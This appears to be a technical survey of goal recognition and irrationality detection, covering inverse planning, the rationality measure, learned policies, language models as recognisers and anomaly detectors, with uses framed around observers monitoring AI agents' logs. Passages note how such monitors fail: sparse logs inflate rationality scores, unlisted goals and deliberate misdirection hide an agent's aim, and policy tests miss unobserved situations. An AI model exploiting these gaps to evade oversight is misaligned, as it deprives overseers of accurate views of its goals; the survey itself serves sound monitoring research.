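Bayesian inverse planning infers an agent's goal from a model of how the agent chooses its actions. In the usual version, the observer calculates the value of every action in every state for each candidate goal. The observer assumes that the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value), so it usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. Multiplying the probabilities of the recorded actions gives P(record | goal).

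This method requires enormous computation in all but small environments. It also treats every bad action as an independent slip, whereas real agents often make a bad plan and then follow it faithfully.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans only part of the way to its goal. The agent draws a random limit on how many states it will explore, searches until it reaches that limit, and heads for a promising state it found. It plans again when it gets there, or earlier if something unexpected happens.

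The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, it extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the observation. It drops hypotheses with little weight, and an optional step can bring back goals it dropped too soon.

This makes it possible to infer a goal from a failed attempt. In one test environment, an agent collects keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. It uses its only key on the first door in front of the blue gem, although it needed to collect two more keys beforehand. The blue gem is now out of reach, so a method that assumes goals always remain achievable would rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short-sighted planner with that goal could easily make this mistake.

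Across four environments, the new method ranked the true goal first in 53% to 78% of cases after a quarter of the trajectory, and in 67% to 91% after three quarters. In the smallest environment, the older method did better by the three-quarter point, at 92% against 67%. In two of the larger ones, it did no better than guessing because its calculations didn't converge in the time allowed. In a pilot study with eight people, the new method's probabilities correlated with human judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a version of the older method that had advance access to the trajectories.

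The non-optimal test traces came from the same planning model that the observer used, which makes the task easier. But the method also worked on trajectories from five human volunteers. After three quarters of a trajectory, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in one environment and 73% in another.

Inverse planning handles wrong observations better than the other methods because the observer can assign each observation a probability of being wrong. If observations are missing, the observer can project each hypothesis through the gap without changing its probability, but only if they know where the gap is and how long it lasts. A log that drops entries without marking the gaps doesn't provide that information. An extension of inverse planning infers the agent's beliefs as well as its goal.

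### When a missing entry is evidence

Most methods treat a missing entry as uninformative. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* points out that if an observer doesn't see an agent where one goal would have taken it, that is evidence for another goal. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the observer would have noticed the agent if it had been there.

Suppose a coding agent has finished its task and the log shows one file edit. Goal A would have taken one edit and goal B four. If the log records each edit with a probability of 90%, the chance of it showing exactly one edit is 0.9 under A and about 0.004 under B, so the record strongly favours A. If that probability is only 30%, the chances are 0.30 and 0.41, and the same record slightly favours B.

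*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) includes such a detection probability in its model. The model also allows for an observer who doesn't know how much of the plan the agent has completed. The method uses task hierarchies, which break down a task such as making soup into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking.

In a simulated kitchen with over 1,000 possible meals, the method's first choice was right for 4.9% of partial traces at the 20% level, 21.8% at 40%, 59.5% at 60% and 66.0% at 80%. An older recogniser that gives a single answer scored 4.0%, 22.0%, 73.0% and 86.0% at the same levels. A simplified version of the new method, which used only plan costs, scored 86.2% at the 80% level. So modelling the missing entries in more detail made the first choice less accurate on all but the sparsest traces. Unlike the older recogniser,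 the new method ranks the possible goals, and the true goal was among its top three for 93.4% of partial traces at the 80% level.

Zhang and colleagues also show how to handle actions unrelated to the goal, such as picking up a plate while making soup. Such an action lowers the probability that the agent is making soup without ruling it out. This approach requires a planner that can insert actions from outside the hierarchy, which existing planners can do only under restrictions.

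*Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems*, the earlier comparison from 2022, shows how easily a strict match can fail. One of the three systems it compares, PANDA-Rec, requires the record to match the beginning of a plan exactly. In the computer game Minecraft, a player making bread harvests wheat and then gathers it, and does this three times. If the record omits a gathering step, so that two harvests appear in a row, PANDA-Rec doesn't recognise the goal. It also fails if the record wrongly lists a chicken instead of the wheat.

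The comparison tested three systems, PANDA-Rec, Elexir-MCTS and RAGeR, on data from Minecraft and a disaster-management simulation, with some actions missing and some details wrong. No system was best throughout. PANDA-Rec did well when the observer had plenty of information about the agent's internal reasoning, and Elexir-MCTS, which treats a plan rather like a sentence to be parsed, did better with less. All three got worse as the data became less reliable, but RAGeR, which looks for analogies with known cases, declined most slowly.

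### Policies learned from demonstrations

An observer who has watched an agent before can learn its habits instead of assuming that it acts efficiently. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, collect examples of an agent pursuing each candidate goal and train one policy per goal to imitate them. Given a new trace, they compare each policy's actions π(*s*ₜ) with the observed actions *a*ₜ and choose the goal with the highest score:

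score = −(1/*T*) × Σ ‖π(*s*ₜ) − *a*ₜ‖²,

where *T* is the number of observed steps. The paper tries three ways of training the policies. Behavioural cloning (BC) learns directly which action the agent took in each state. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the agent's, and AIRL does something similar while also learning a reward function.

Most of the experiments use a 9-by-9 grid with one obstacle and up to six goals. Each goal has ten example trajectories, seven for training and three for testing. The baseline, GRAQL, learns the value of actions for each goal by trial and error, so it assumes efficient behaviour.

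One experiment tested agents that take efficient routes but always favour the same one for each goal. The agent always went north first to reach the north-eastern goal and east first to reach the south-eastern one, so an initial move east should be enough to identify the goal. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20% to 40% of the trajectory. GRAQL scored between about 0.3 and 0.5, no better than chance, because going east first is an equally efficient way to reach either goal.

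In another experiment, the agent turned around and back again before each action, without changing its path. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for perfect recognition. Scores in brackets are for agents that took the shortest path without the extra turns.

| Goals | Observed | GRAQL | GRAIL with BC | GRAIL with GAIL | GRAIL with AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
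| 2 | 10% | 0.83 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.73) | 0.57 (0.71) | 0.53 (0.66) |
| 2 | 20% | 0.90 (0.93) | 0.90 (0.87) | 0.79 (0.92) | 0.77 (0.90) |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.93) | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.84 (0.94) |
| 4 | 10% | 0.46 (0.72) | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.51 (0.64) | 0.48 (0.60) |
| 4 | 20% | 0.68 (0.90) | 0.73 (0.82) | 0.75 (0.89) | 0.72 (0.85) |
| 4 | 30% | 0.81 (0.97) | 1.00 (0.93) | 0.83 (0.95) | 0.80 (0.93) |
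| 6 | 10% | 0.31 (0.51) | 0.42 (0.37) | 0.47 (0.58) | 0.45 (0.53) |
| 6 | 20% | 0.51 (0.81) | 0.63 (0.71) | 0.71 (0.85) | 0.68 (0.81) |
| 6 | 30% | 0.57 (0.87) | 0.84 (0.79) | 0.79 (0.92) | 0.77 (0.89) |

With the extra turns and six goals, every version of GRAIL beat GRAQL by a wide margin. With two goals, GRAQL and BC scored about the same, and the other two versions of GRAIL did worse. GRAQL scored best on shortest-path agents with two or four goals. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. For example, with two goals and 10% observed, the standard deviations for GRAQL and BC were above 0.3.

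Elhadad and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm with four possible targets, showing the recogniser only 2% of each trajectory. BC did best when the arm's movements were noisy. It also trained faster on the grid, taking about 5 seconds per goal, compared with 300 for GRAQL.

GRAIL needs earlier traces, labelled with the correct goals, from the same agent or one with the same habits. It scores each step separately, so the observer can skip missing steps, and a single wrong entry has a limited effect on the average over a long trace. But the learned policies reproduce the agent's bad habits along with its good ones. An agent that always spins before moving will match its learned policy perfectly, so the observer needs another standard to judge whether spinning is sensible.

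The list of goals is also closed. GRAIL always picks the best-scoring candidate, even if all of them fit badly and the agent is doing something else. The newer *WoRD* (2026), which infers where an agent is heading from noisy position measurements, also assumes that the observer has a complete list of possible destinations.

### Language models as goal recognisers

Nobody has a full planning model of a developer's computer, and few observers have labelled demonstrations for every goal. A language model might infer the goal without either, using general knowledge of the usual goals of people and programs.

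*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on standard planning problems. The prompt contained the rules of the environment, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. The models had to score each goal and return the highest-scoring goal or goals. An answer counted as accurate if it included the true goal. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with landmark counting as the baseline.

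| Actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 | 3.0 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

When only 10% of the actions are visible, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, has lower precision than landmarks, at 27.6% compared with 39.4%. Precision divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned. GPT-OSS-20B seems to beat landmarks easily because it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for landmarks. Similarly, GPT-5.4 appears to get worse as the share of visible actions rises from 10% to 30% because the number of goals it returned fell from 4.6 to 2.0. Its precision rose from 14.9% to 22.4%.

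GPT-4o's performance barely improved when it saw more of the record. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on its general expectations and did not integrate new evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. Qwen often returned no output.

GPT-OSS-20B probably did far more reasoning than GPT-5.4 before it answered, since it generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200. The prompt also asked for scores before an explanation, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand had no chance to work through the problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a small model is better at this task than a frontier one. OpenAI has also released stronger models since.

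The prompt also left out the fact that actions might be missing. Some models flagged the recorded sequence as impossible, since a block can't be put down before it has been picked up. Qwen sometimes refused to continue, and in one case GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same score. An observer who uses a language model this way should tell it that the log has gaps, ask it to reason before scoring, and repeat the question with the goals in a different order. The study did not include incorrect observations.

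### What the percentages measure

"30% observed" means different things in different experiments. Ramírez and Geffner, like Gusmão and colleagues, sampled actions from the whole plan, so even a sparse record may include an action from near the end. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and the GRAIL experiment on habits, used only the start of the trajectory, when the paths to different goals may still coincide. A random 30% is therefore usually easier to interpret than the first 30%.

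A coding agent's log often leaves out whole categories of event. One of Ramírez and Geffner's problem sets comes close to this. An observer has to tell whether someone is making breakfast, lunch or dinner, but can only see them taking objects and using appliances. When at least half of these actions were recorded, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely. Even when all of them were recorded, an average of 1.47 of the three meals ranked as most likely.

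## Flagging behaviour that suits no candidate goal

Most recognition methods rank the candidate goals, so one goal always comes first, even if the agent's behaviour serves none of them well. To call behaviour irrational without knowing the goal, the observer needs a test that gives the same result whichever candidate is the true goal.

### More costly whatever the goal

Masters and Sardina call behaviour irrational only if it adds to the cost of reaching every candidate goal. In their kitchen example, the possible dishes are eggs, potatoes and soup, and heating the oven is irrational because it adds to the cost of all three.

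Let *C*(*g*) be the cost of the cheapest plan for goal *g*, and *C*(*o*, *g*) the cost of the cheapest plan for *g* that contains the observed actions *o* in order. A record *o*′ is strictly less rational than a record *o* if

*C*(*o*′, *g*) > *C*(*o*, *g*) for every candidate goal *g*.

It is uniformly less rational if, in addition, the increase is the same for every goal.

Suppose that switching on the oven adds 1 minute to every dish. A record of that action is uniformly less rational than an empty record. Now suppose the agent instead gets out the frying pan (1 minute), peels potatoes (5 minutes) and opens a can of soup (1 minute), each of which helps with only one dish. This wastes 6 minutes if the goal is eggs, 2 if it is potatoes and 6 if it is soup. The record is strictly less rational than an empty one, but not uniformly.

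The simplest behaviour that affects every candidate goal equally is ending up back at the start, as when a coding agent renames a file and then renames it back. An agent can also end up somewhere new without getting closer to or further from any goal, or zigzag so that it makes equal progress towards every goal.

The test is lenient because it flags the agent only if the cost rises for every candidate goal. It also just compares one record with another, so it doesn't measure how irrational the behaviour is.

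### Confidence that grows as the agent goes in circles

Masters and Sardina show that the cost-difference method, a standard recogniser, becomes more confident when an agent behaves erratically. They place an agent on a grid with three possible destinations. It sets off efficiently towards goal 1, then starts walking in circles, returning to the same square each time. With β = 0.1, the method gives goal 1 a probability of 0.42 on the agent's first visit to the square, 0.47 on the second and 0.48 on the tenth.

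The cause is the 1 in the method's score for each goal, 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the cost difference. For example, at β = 0.1, two goals with cost differences of 0 and 10 have scores of 0.50 and 0.27, which become probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 when scaled to sum to 1. If the agent then moves in a circle that adds 20 to each cost difference, the scores fall to 0.12 and 0.05, but the probabilities become 0.72 and 0.28.

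Both scores have fallen sharply. The drop would be a useful warning, but the scaling hides it. A's lead has also grown, because the 1 reduces a high score more than a low one, and its effect shrinks as the costs rise. With further circles, A's probability approaches 0.73. Masters and Sardina prove that the leading goal always gains probability in this way when behaviour becomes uniformly less rational. The journal version of their paper, *Expecting the unexpected*, adds that even slight inefficiency has this effect, though it may be noticeable only when the agent is highly irrational.

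In another test, the agent zigzags across the grid. With β = 1, the method gives goal 3 a probability of 0.98 at one point and half a dozen steps later gives goal 1 more than 0.99. An observer who checked at only one of these points would get a confident answer.

The method swings like this because it almost entirely ignores how the agent reached its current square. On a grid, the cost difference for a goal is the cost of the path so far, plus the cost from the current square to the goal, minus *C*(*g*). The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it can't change the ranking. Masters and Sardiña prove in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that in path-planning an observer can recognise goals from the starting point and current location alone. Ignoring the path saves computation but discards the evidence that the agent has been wandering.

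The alternative formula by Vered and colleagues, which divides *C*(*g*) by *C*(*o*, *g*), has a different fault. If an agent circles its starting square twice, its movement doesn't favour any of the three goals, but the formula gives the farthest one 0.37 and the nearest 0.30. The circling adds the same distance to every journey, so it lowers the ratio least for the farthest goal.

### The rationality measure

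Masters and Sardina build their measure from the same ratios, but before scaling, while the collapse is still visible:

RM = max over all candidate goals *g* of *C*(*g*) / *C*(*o*, *g*).

The rationality measure (RM) is 1 if the observed actions fit an optimal plan for at least one candidate goal, and it falls towards 0 as the actions become wasteful for all of them. RM is the maximum score across the candidate goals, so the agent is assessed against the goal its actions fit best.

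Suppose the delivery robot may be heading for room A, 10 minutes away, or room B, 12 minutes away. Before going to either, it drives to the basement and back, which takes 10 minutes. The ratios are 10/20 = 0.5 for A and 12/22 = 0.545 for B, so RM is 0.545.

If we add a third candidate, an annex 40 minutes away, its ratio is 40/50, so RM rises to 0.8 even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. Adding a goal can never lower RM, because RM is the highest ratio among the candidates. A long list of goals therefore makes any agent look more rational, especially if it includes goals that take a long time to reach.

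RM also ignores prior probabilities, so an annex that the robot visits once a year counts as much as a room it visits daily. The observer can drop very unlikely goals before calculating RM, or report the smallest extra time alongside it. In this example the smallest extra time is 10 minutes, with or without the annex. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also scores how efficiently observed actions use resources towards the available goals, so its score depends on the list of goals too.

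RM doesn't rise again when the agent's behaviour improves. If the robot drives straight from the lobby to room B after its basement trip, RM stays at 0.545 all the way, because the 10 wasted minutes still count. Masters and Sardina leave open how an observer should regain confidence in an agent that seems to be acting rationally again.

An agent with a low RM may still be making slow, wasteful progress towards one particular goal. Observers can sometimes recognise that goal easily, as people did in the robot-arm experiment in *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*.

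### A formula that adjusts its own confidence

Masters and Sardina use RM to correct the cost-difference method. Their formula drops the 1 and sets β from the agent's own record:

P(*g* | record) ∝ exp(−βΔ), where β = RM^γ.

As before, the observer can multiply this by the prior probability of each goal. The constant γ controls how quickly confidence falls as RM falls. With γ = 2, the robot's RM of 0.545 gives β ≈ 0.3. If one of two goals has a cost difference 2 minutes lower than the other's, its probability is 0.64, compared with 0.88 for a perfectly efficient agent. The only extra computation is finding the lowest-cost plan for each goal, which the observer can do in advance.

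The formula gives the goals increasingly similar probabilities as the agent goes in circles. With γ = 2, the probability of goal 1 is 0.98 on the first visit to the square, 0.58 on the second, 0.43 on the third and 0.34 on the tenth, when the three goals are almost equally likely. RM falls from 1 to 0.07.

The table shows the zigzag path at five successive points. Both formulas always rank the goals in the same order, so the leading goal is the same under both.

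| Point | Leading goal | Standard formula (β = 1) | Self-adjusting formula (γ = 2) | RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| w | 3 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| x | 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| y | 1 | over 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| z | 3 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The leading goal still changes at every point, but the self-adjusting formula no longer makes each change look near-certain. For an observer looking for irrational behaviour, RM is more dependable than the probabilities. RM falls at every step, while the leading goal's probability rises from 0.39 to 0.60 between x and y.

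That rise contradicts one of the paper's theorems, under which the gap between any two goals' probabilities shrinks whenever behaviour becomes strictly less rational. Between x and y the cost of every goal goes up, yet the gap between the probabilities of goals 1 and 2 grows from 0.04 to 0.33. The paper's proof sketch relies on β falling but does not account for the goals' cost differences, which can move apart at the same time. A weaker claim does hold, that the odds between any two goals move towards even if behaviour becomes uniformly less rational, because β then falls while the cost differences stay the same distance apart.

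The formula also depends on the units of cost. Measuring the robot's journeys in seconds instead of minutes leaves RM unchanged but makes every cost difference 60 times larger, which raises the probability from 0.64 to almost 1. The observer therefore has to choose units in which a difference of 1 is modest evidence.

### What missing entries do to the score

RM has a useful property when the record is incomplete: deleting observations can never lower it. The proof takes a few lines.

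A plan fits a record if it contains every recorded action in the recorded order. Take a record *o* and delete some of its entries to get a shorter record *o*⁻. Any plan that fits *o* also fits *o*⁻, since it still contains the remaining actions in order. The plans that fit *o*⁻ therefore include all those that fit *o*, and perhaps some cheaper ones. So for every goal *g*,

*C*(*o*⁻, *g*) ≤ *C*(*o*, *g*), and hence *C*(*g*) / *C*(*o*⁻, *g*) ≥ *C*(*g*) / *C*(*o*, *g*).

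No ratio has fallen, so the largest one hasn't either, and RM(*o*⁻) ≥ RM(*o*).

Missing entries therefore can't explain a low RM. If an incomplete log gives 0.5, the complete log would have given 0.5 or less. So a low RM is evidence of irrationality relative to the list of goals, even if many entries are missing. How low it must be to justify an alarm depends on how often sensible agents score that low.

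A high score on a sparse trace is only weak evidence of rationality. If the log omits the robot's visit to the basement, RM rises from 0.545 to 1, and an empty log also gives an RM of 1. Timestamps can reveal some of what is missing. If the robot took 22 minutes to make a 12-minute journey, it spent 10 minutes on something the log doesn't show.

The self-adjusting formula has the same weakness. Missing entries can only raise RM, and therefore β, so the formula tends to give a higher estimate of the agent's rationality when the observer has less data.

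The proof requires every entry in the record to be genuine, because a recorded action that the agent never took can lower RM just as a wasteful one would. In *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, Masters and Vered warn that researchers use "noise" both for false observations and for inefficient behaviour that really happened, and so may believe they have allowed for both when they have allowed for only one. Here, confusing the two could mean blaming the agent for a logging fault.

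The planning program can also make RM too low if it misses the lowest-cost plan that fits the record, because it then overstates *C*(*o*, *g*). To check for this, the observer can divide the cost of any known plan for each goal by a proven lower limit on *C*(*o*, *g*). The largest of these ratios is an upper limit on the true RM, so if it is low, planner error isn't the cause.

### When the true goal is not on the list

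A low RM can also mean that the agent is efficiently pursuing a goal that the observer hasn't thought of. Many recognition methods rule this out by assuming that the list of goals is complete, an assumption that Elhadad and colleagues describe as standard in much of the field.

*WoRD* tested what happens when the list of candidate goals omits the true one. In a simple simulated scene with two destinations, it removed the true destination from the list and added two others that lay away from the agent's path. An older recogniser, OWR, ended with full confidence in a wrong destination in all 200 runs. A particle filter, which tracks many weighted guesses about the agent's movement, had at least 90% confidence in a wrong destination in 38% of runs, and WoRD's own method did in 3%.

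WoRD's result is better, but its average confidence in its top candidate was still 0.80, barely below the particle filter's 0.82, even though all three candidates were wrong. An even split would have given each candidate 0.33. The observer therefore needs a separate check on whether any candidate fits the behaviour.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) propose a way to flag such behaviour in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The observer is a robot that infers what a person wants from how the person guides its arm. The robot infers the rationality parameter β together with the objective, instead of treating β as fixed. It flags the behaviour if the most likely value of β is below a chosen threshold for every candidate objective. Since the size of β depends on the scale of the costs, Bobu and colleagues fix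 that scale before comparing values.

In their example, the robot moved a cup to a table and considered three objectives: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Given a perfect demonstration of staying close to the table, the robot identified that objective with the highest available β. A real person's imperfect demonstration led to the same objective with a somewhat lower β. The last demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the three objectives. The robot assigned almost equal probability to all the objectives, with the lowest values of β.

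That demonstration was optimal for its actual purpose. A low β, like a low RM, therefore doesn't show whether an agent is irrational or is rationally pursuing an unlisted goal. Deliberate misdirection can also look like irrationality, since an agent trying to hide its goal may take an inefficient route.

The opposite error, overlooking that the true objective is missing from the list, is harder to notice. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a listed objective may fit the behaviour so well that the mismatch looks like slight noise, and that this becomes more likely as the list grows richer. They suggest collecting more demonstrations because, although each may suit some objective on the list, eventually no single objective will suit them all.

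How an observer should treat behaviour that fits no candidate goal depends on their purpose. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, describes a person pushing a robot to make it keep its distance. If the robot's list of objectives doesn't include keeping its distance, it may adjust the wrong objective, so the paper recommends learning less from pushes that seem irrelevant. That makes sense for a robot designed to help, but an observer checking an AI agent should investigate such behaviour, since it may be the only sign of an unlisted goal.

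The list of candidate goals can leave out combinations because it treats the candidates as alternatives. The cook who gets out a frying pan, peels potatoes and opens a can of soup looks erratic to an observer who assumes one dish, but may sensibly be making three. Masters and Vered note that recognition methods usually assume a single goal, and that an observer could arguably combine several unordered goals into one.

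Most methods also assume the goal never changes. Suppose the delivery robot drives 9 minutes towards room A before its user redirects it to room B, 11 minutes from its current position. It takes the shortest route on both legs, yet RM is 12/20, or 0.6. In the work Masters and Vered surveyed, only Baker and colleagues explicitly handled changing goals.

An agent can also care about something that the observer's model leaves out. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who always walks to the grocery shop through a park, although another route is just as quick. If the park route took longer, the walk would look wasteful whatever the destination, because the model gives no value to the park.

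Adding more goals to the list can reduce accuracy. In a related test, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75% when the list gained six irrelevant destinations, though its average top confidence also fell, from 0.91 to 0.60. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead models observers who generate possible goals from what they see and then weigh them by Bayesian inference. But goals generated this way tend to fit the behaviour they were generated from. In the extreme case, walking in a circle ten times is perfectly efficient if the goal is to "walk in a circle ten times". The observer should therefore give contrived goals a low prior probability and test any new goal on traces that were not used to generate it.

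For example, suppose the basement has a charging point. "Recharge, then deliver to room B" takes at least 22 minutes, so adding it to the list raises the RM of the robot's journey from 0.545 to 1. Recharging is a good explanation for the detour if the robot makes the trip only on days when its battery is low, but not if it makes the trip just as often with a full battery.

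## Comparing actions with expected behaviour and setting an alarm threshold

An observer who has watched an agent for a while can look for odd behaviour without the list of candidate goals that the rationality measure depends on. They build a model of how the agent normally acts and check whether new actions fit it. If the delivery robot almost always takes the lift, a morning spent using ramps stands out whatever the robot is delivering. But the check only detects departures from normal behaviour, and those departures may be perfectly sensible.

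### Testing a hypothesised policy

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a test of whether an agent is following a hypothesised policy, which gives the probability of each action at each step. These probabilities usually change from step to step, so the observer needs a score that compares each action with the prediction for that step, rather than just a count of how often the agent takes each action.

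One of the paper's three score functions divides the probability of the action taken at each step by the probability of the most likely action, then averages these ratios over all steps. The table shows the calculation for a five-step example from the paper.

| Step | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
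| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.47. An agent that followed the policy would average 0.81, and would score 0.47 or less about once in 300 attempts. So after five actions, the observer already has good reason to doubt that the agent is following the policy.

The second score function compares the probability of the action taken with the probabilities of actions drawn at random from the policy. The third compares how often the agent took each action overall with how often the policy predicts it. Each function misses some differences between policies, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy combine them.

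Exact calculations like the one above become impractical for long traces, so the algorithm uses simulation. At each step it draws an action from the hypothesised policy, which builds up an artificial trace alongside the real one. The test statistic is

*T* = (1/*t*) × Σ [*z*(real actions so far) − *z*(artificial actions so far)],

where *z* is the score and the sum runs over the *t* steps observed. The algorithm then draws more artificial traces, usually 50, and calculates *T* for each to find out how much it varies by chance. It fits a skew-normal distribution to these values, which is a bell curve that can lean to one side, because early in a trace the values are often lopsided.

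The p-value is the probability of a *T* at least as extreme as the real one if the agent is following the policy. The observer rejects the policy if the p-value is below a chosen level, which was 0.01 in the experiments. The algorithm approximates the p-value by dividing the height of the fitted curve at the real *T* by the height of its peak. This is quite rough, since a ratio of 0.01 on a symmetrical bell curve corresponds to a true p-value of about 0.0024, which makes a single check about four times stricter than it appears.

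Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, in which agents acted at random with changing probabilities. The hypothesised policy was correct in half of them. With most combinations of scores, the test was correct at nearly every step, whether agents could choose from 2, 10 or 20 actions. The third score did very badly alone because, over a long run, all these agents took every action about equally often.

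The test did less well on agents that adapted to each other in 78 simple games. It generally accepted correct hypothesised policies but failed to reject many wrong ones, because a policy also covers situations that may never arise. If the real and hypothesised policies differ only in those situations, the test can't tell them apart. For example, an observer who has seen a coding agent only when its code passed its tests can't tell what it does when they fail. Accuracy improved when the other player acted at random, since this exposed more of the policy.

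The method also assumes that the observer has all the information the policy depends on. If a coding agent reads a note that the log omits, the predicted probabilities for its next action may be wrong even if the observer has the right policy.

### Learning normal behaviour from past traces

An observer rarely has a policy ready to test, but may have many past traces. Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, train a neural network to imitate normal traces, taking earlier steps into account. The network gives each action a number, which it then converts into a probability. Wang and colleagues treat these numbers as the values of the actions, and their average, weighted by the probabilities, as the value of the state. They then calculate two features over a sliding window of recent steps:

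- Action optimality measures how far the values of the agent's actions fall below those of the network's preferred actions.
- Sequential association measures how consistently the value of the state rises over time. It is 1 if the value rises at every step, as it should when an agent is getting steadily closer to its goal.

Part of the training encourages the network to assign rising values to successive states in normal traces. Wang and colleagues prove that the true values rise for an optimal agent in a predictable environment where every step before the goal carries the same penalty. Finally, an algorithm called an isolation forest draws a boundary around the normal traces, and the detector flags any trace outside it.

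"Action optimality" is a misleading name because the feature measures how typical an action is. The network learns only what normal agents did, and typical actions are optimal only if normal agents act optimally.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on a simulated lunar lander, taxis in the Chinese city of Chengdu, and ships in the Bass Strait off Australia. All the anomalies were artificial. In the table, recall is the percentage of anomalous traces that the detector flagged, and precision is the percentage of flagged traces that were anomalous.

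| Data | Anomaly | Anomalous traces | Recall | Precision | F1 | Best F1 of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Poorly trained pilot | 5% | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 96.4 |
| Lander | Noisy measurements | 5% | 99.1 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Taxis | Detours | 14.3% | 84.0 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 65.2 |
| Taxis | Random moves | 14.3% | 81.6 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 45.6 |
| Ships | Detours | 9.1% | 63.9 | 28.7 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
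| Ships | Noisy measurements | 9.1% | 76.0 | 32.5 | 45.5 | 23.7 |

The detector did best where all normal agents had the same goal and worst on the ships, which have many destinations and no roads to keep them on similar routes. Wang and colleagues tuned every method for its best F1 score. A real observer often has no labelled anomalies to tune on, so their results would probably be worse.

The detector uses a window of steps because one action often reveals little. In *Know Your Enemy*, Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion (2023) trained classifiers on a simulated football game to tell normal goalkeepers from adversarial ones, which win by confusing the kicker. The best classifier that saw a single moment was right about 71% of the time, while one that saw the whole sequence was right about 98%. The second was also a different kind of model, so seeing the whole sequence may not explain all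 of the gain.

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) extends these ideas with a model that learns how a group of robots normally moves and flags members that work against the group. Other recent detectors, including *TrajAD* (2026), apply them to the logs of language model agents.

### Unusual behaviour can be sensible

The adversarial goalkeepers win regularly even though they contort themselves on the ground instead of defending the goal in any recognisable way. This behaviour looks irrational but serves their aim of winning well. An observer would therefore be wrong to conclude that they are irrational, even though a detector can correctly flag them as unusual.

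The same thing happens whenever an agent finds a better plan. If the delivery robot discovers a corridor that saves three minutes, its first trip that way will set off an alarm. A habitual mistake sets off no alarm, because the model learns bad habits as normal, just as GRAIL's policies do. *CroTad* (2025), which describes a detector for vehicle routes, avoids using rarity as a sign of an anomaly because frequent detours can form large clusters and some normal routes are rare.

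An observer can reduce the first kind of error by including the circumstances in the model. Ships change course to avoid storms, so a detour that would be suspicious in calm water may be sensible in a gale. *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Jeon and Kim, 2026) added wind and wave data to Wang and colleagues' detector, with an adjustment for rare weather. The share of normal voyages wrongly flagged fell from 12.0% to 9.7%, and recall rose from 78% to 83%. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from the weather data, since a version without the adjustment wrongly flagged 9.8%. The benefit depended on how the model used the data, however, since simply adding the weather to the network's inputs gave no better F1 score than leaving it out.

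Another approach is to learn what normal agents are trying to achieve instead of what they do. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that infer a reward function from the behaviour of the majority and use it to find outliers. In principle, taking a new corridor would then score well because it delivers the parcel sooner. Habitual mistakes remain a problem, because if every robot visits the basement, the method may infer that they value going there.

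An alarm from a model of normal behaviour is only a reason to examine a trace. To judge whether the behaviour was irrational, or to find habitual mistakes, the observer still has to score the actions against a known or inferred goal.

### Base rates and the choice of threshold

Most detectors score each trace, and the observer chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Suppose 1% of 10,000 traces are irrational, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

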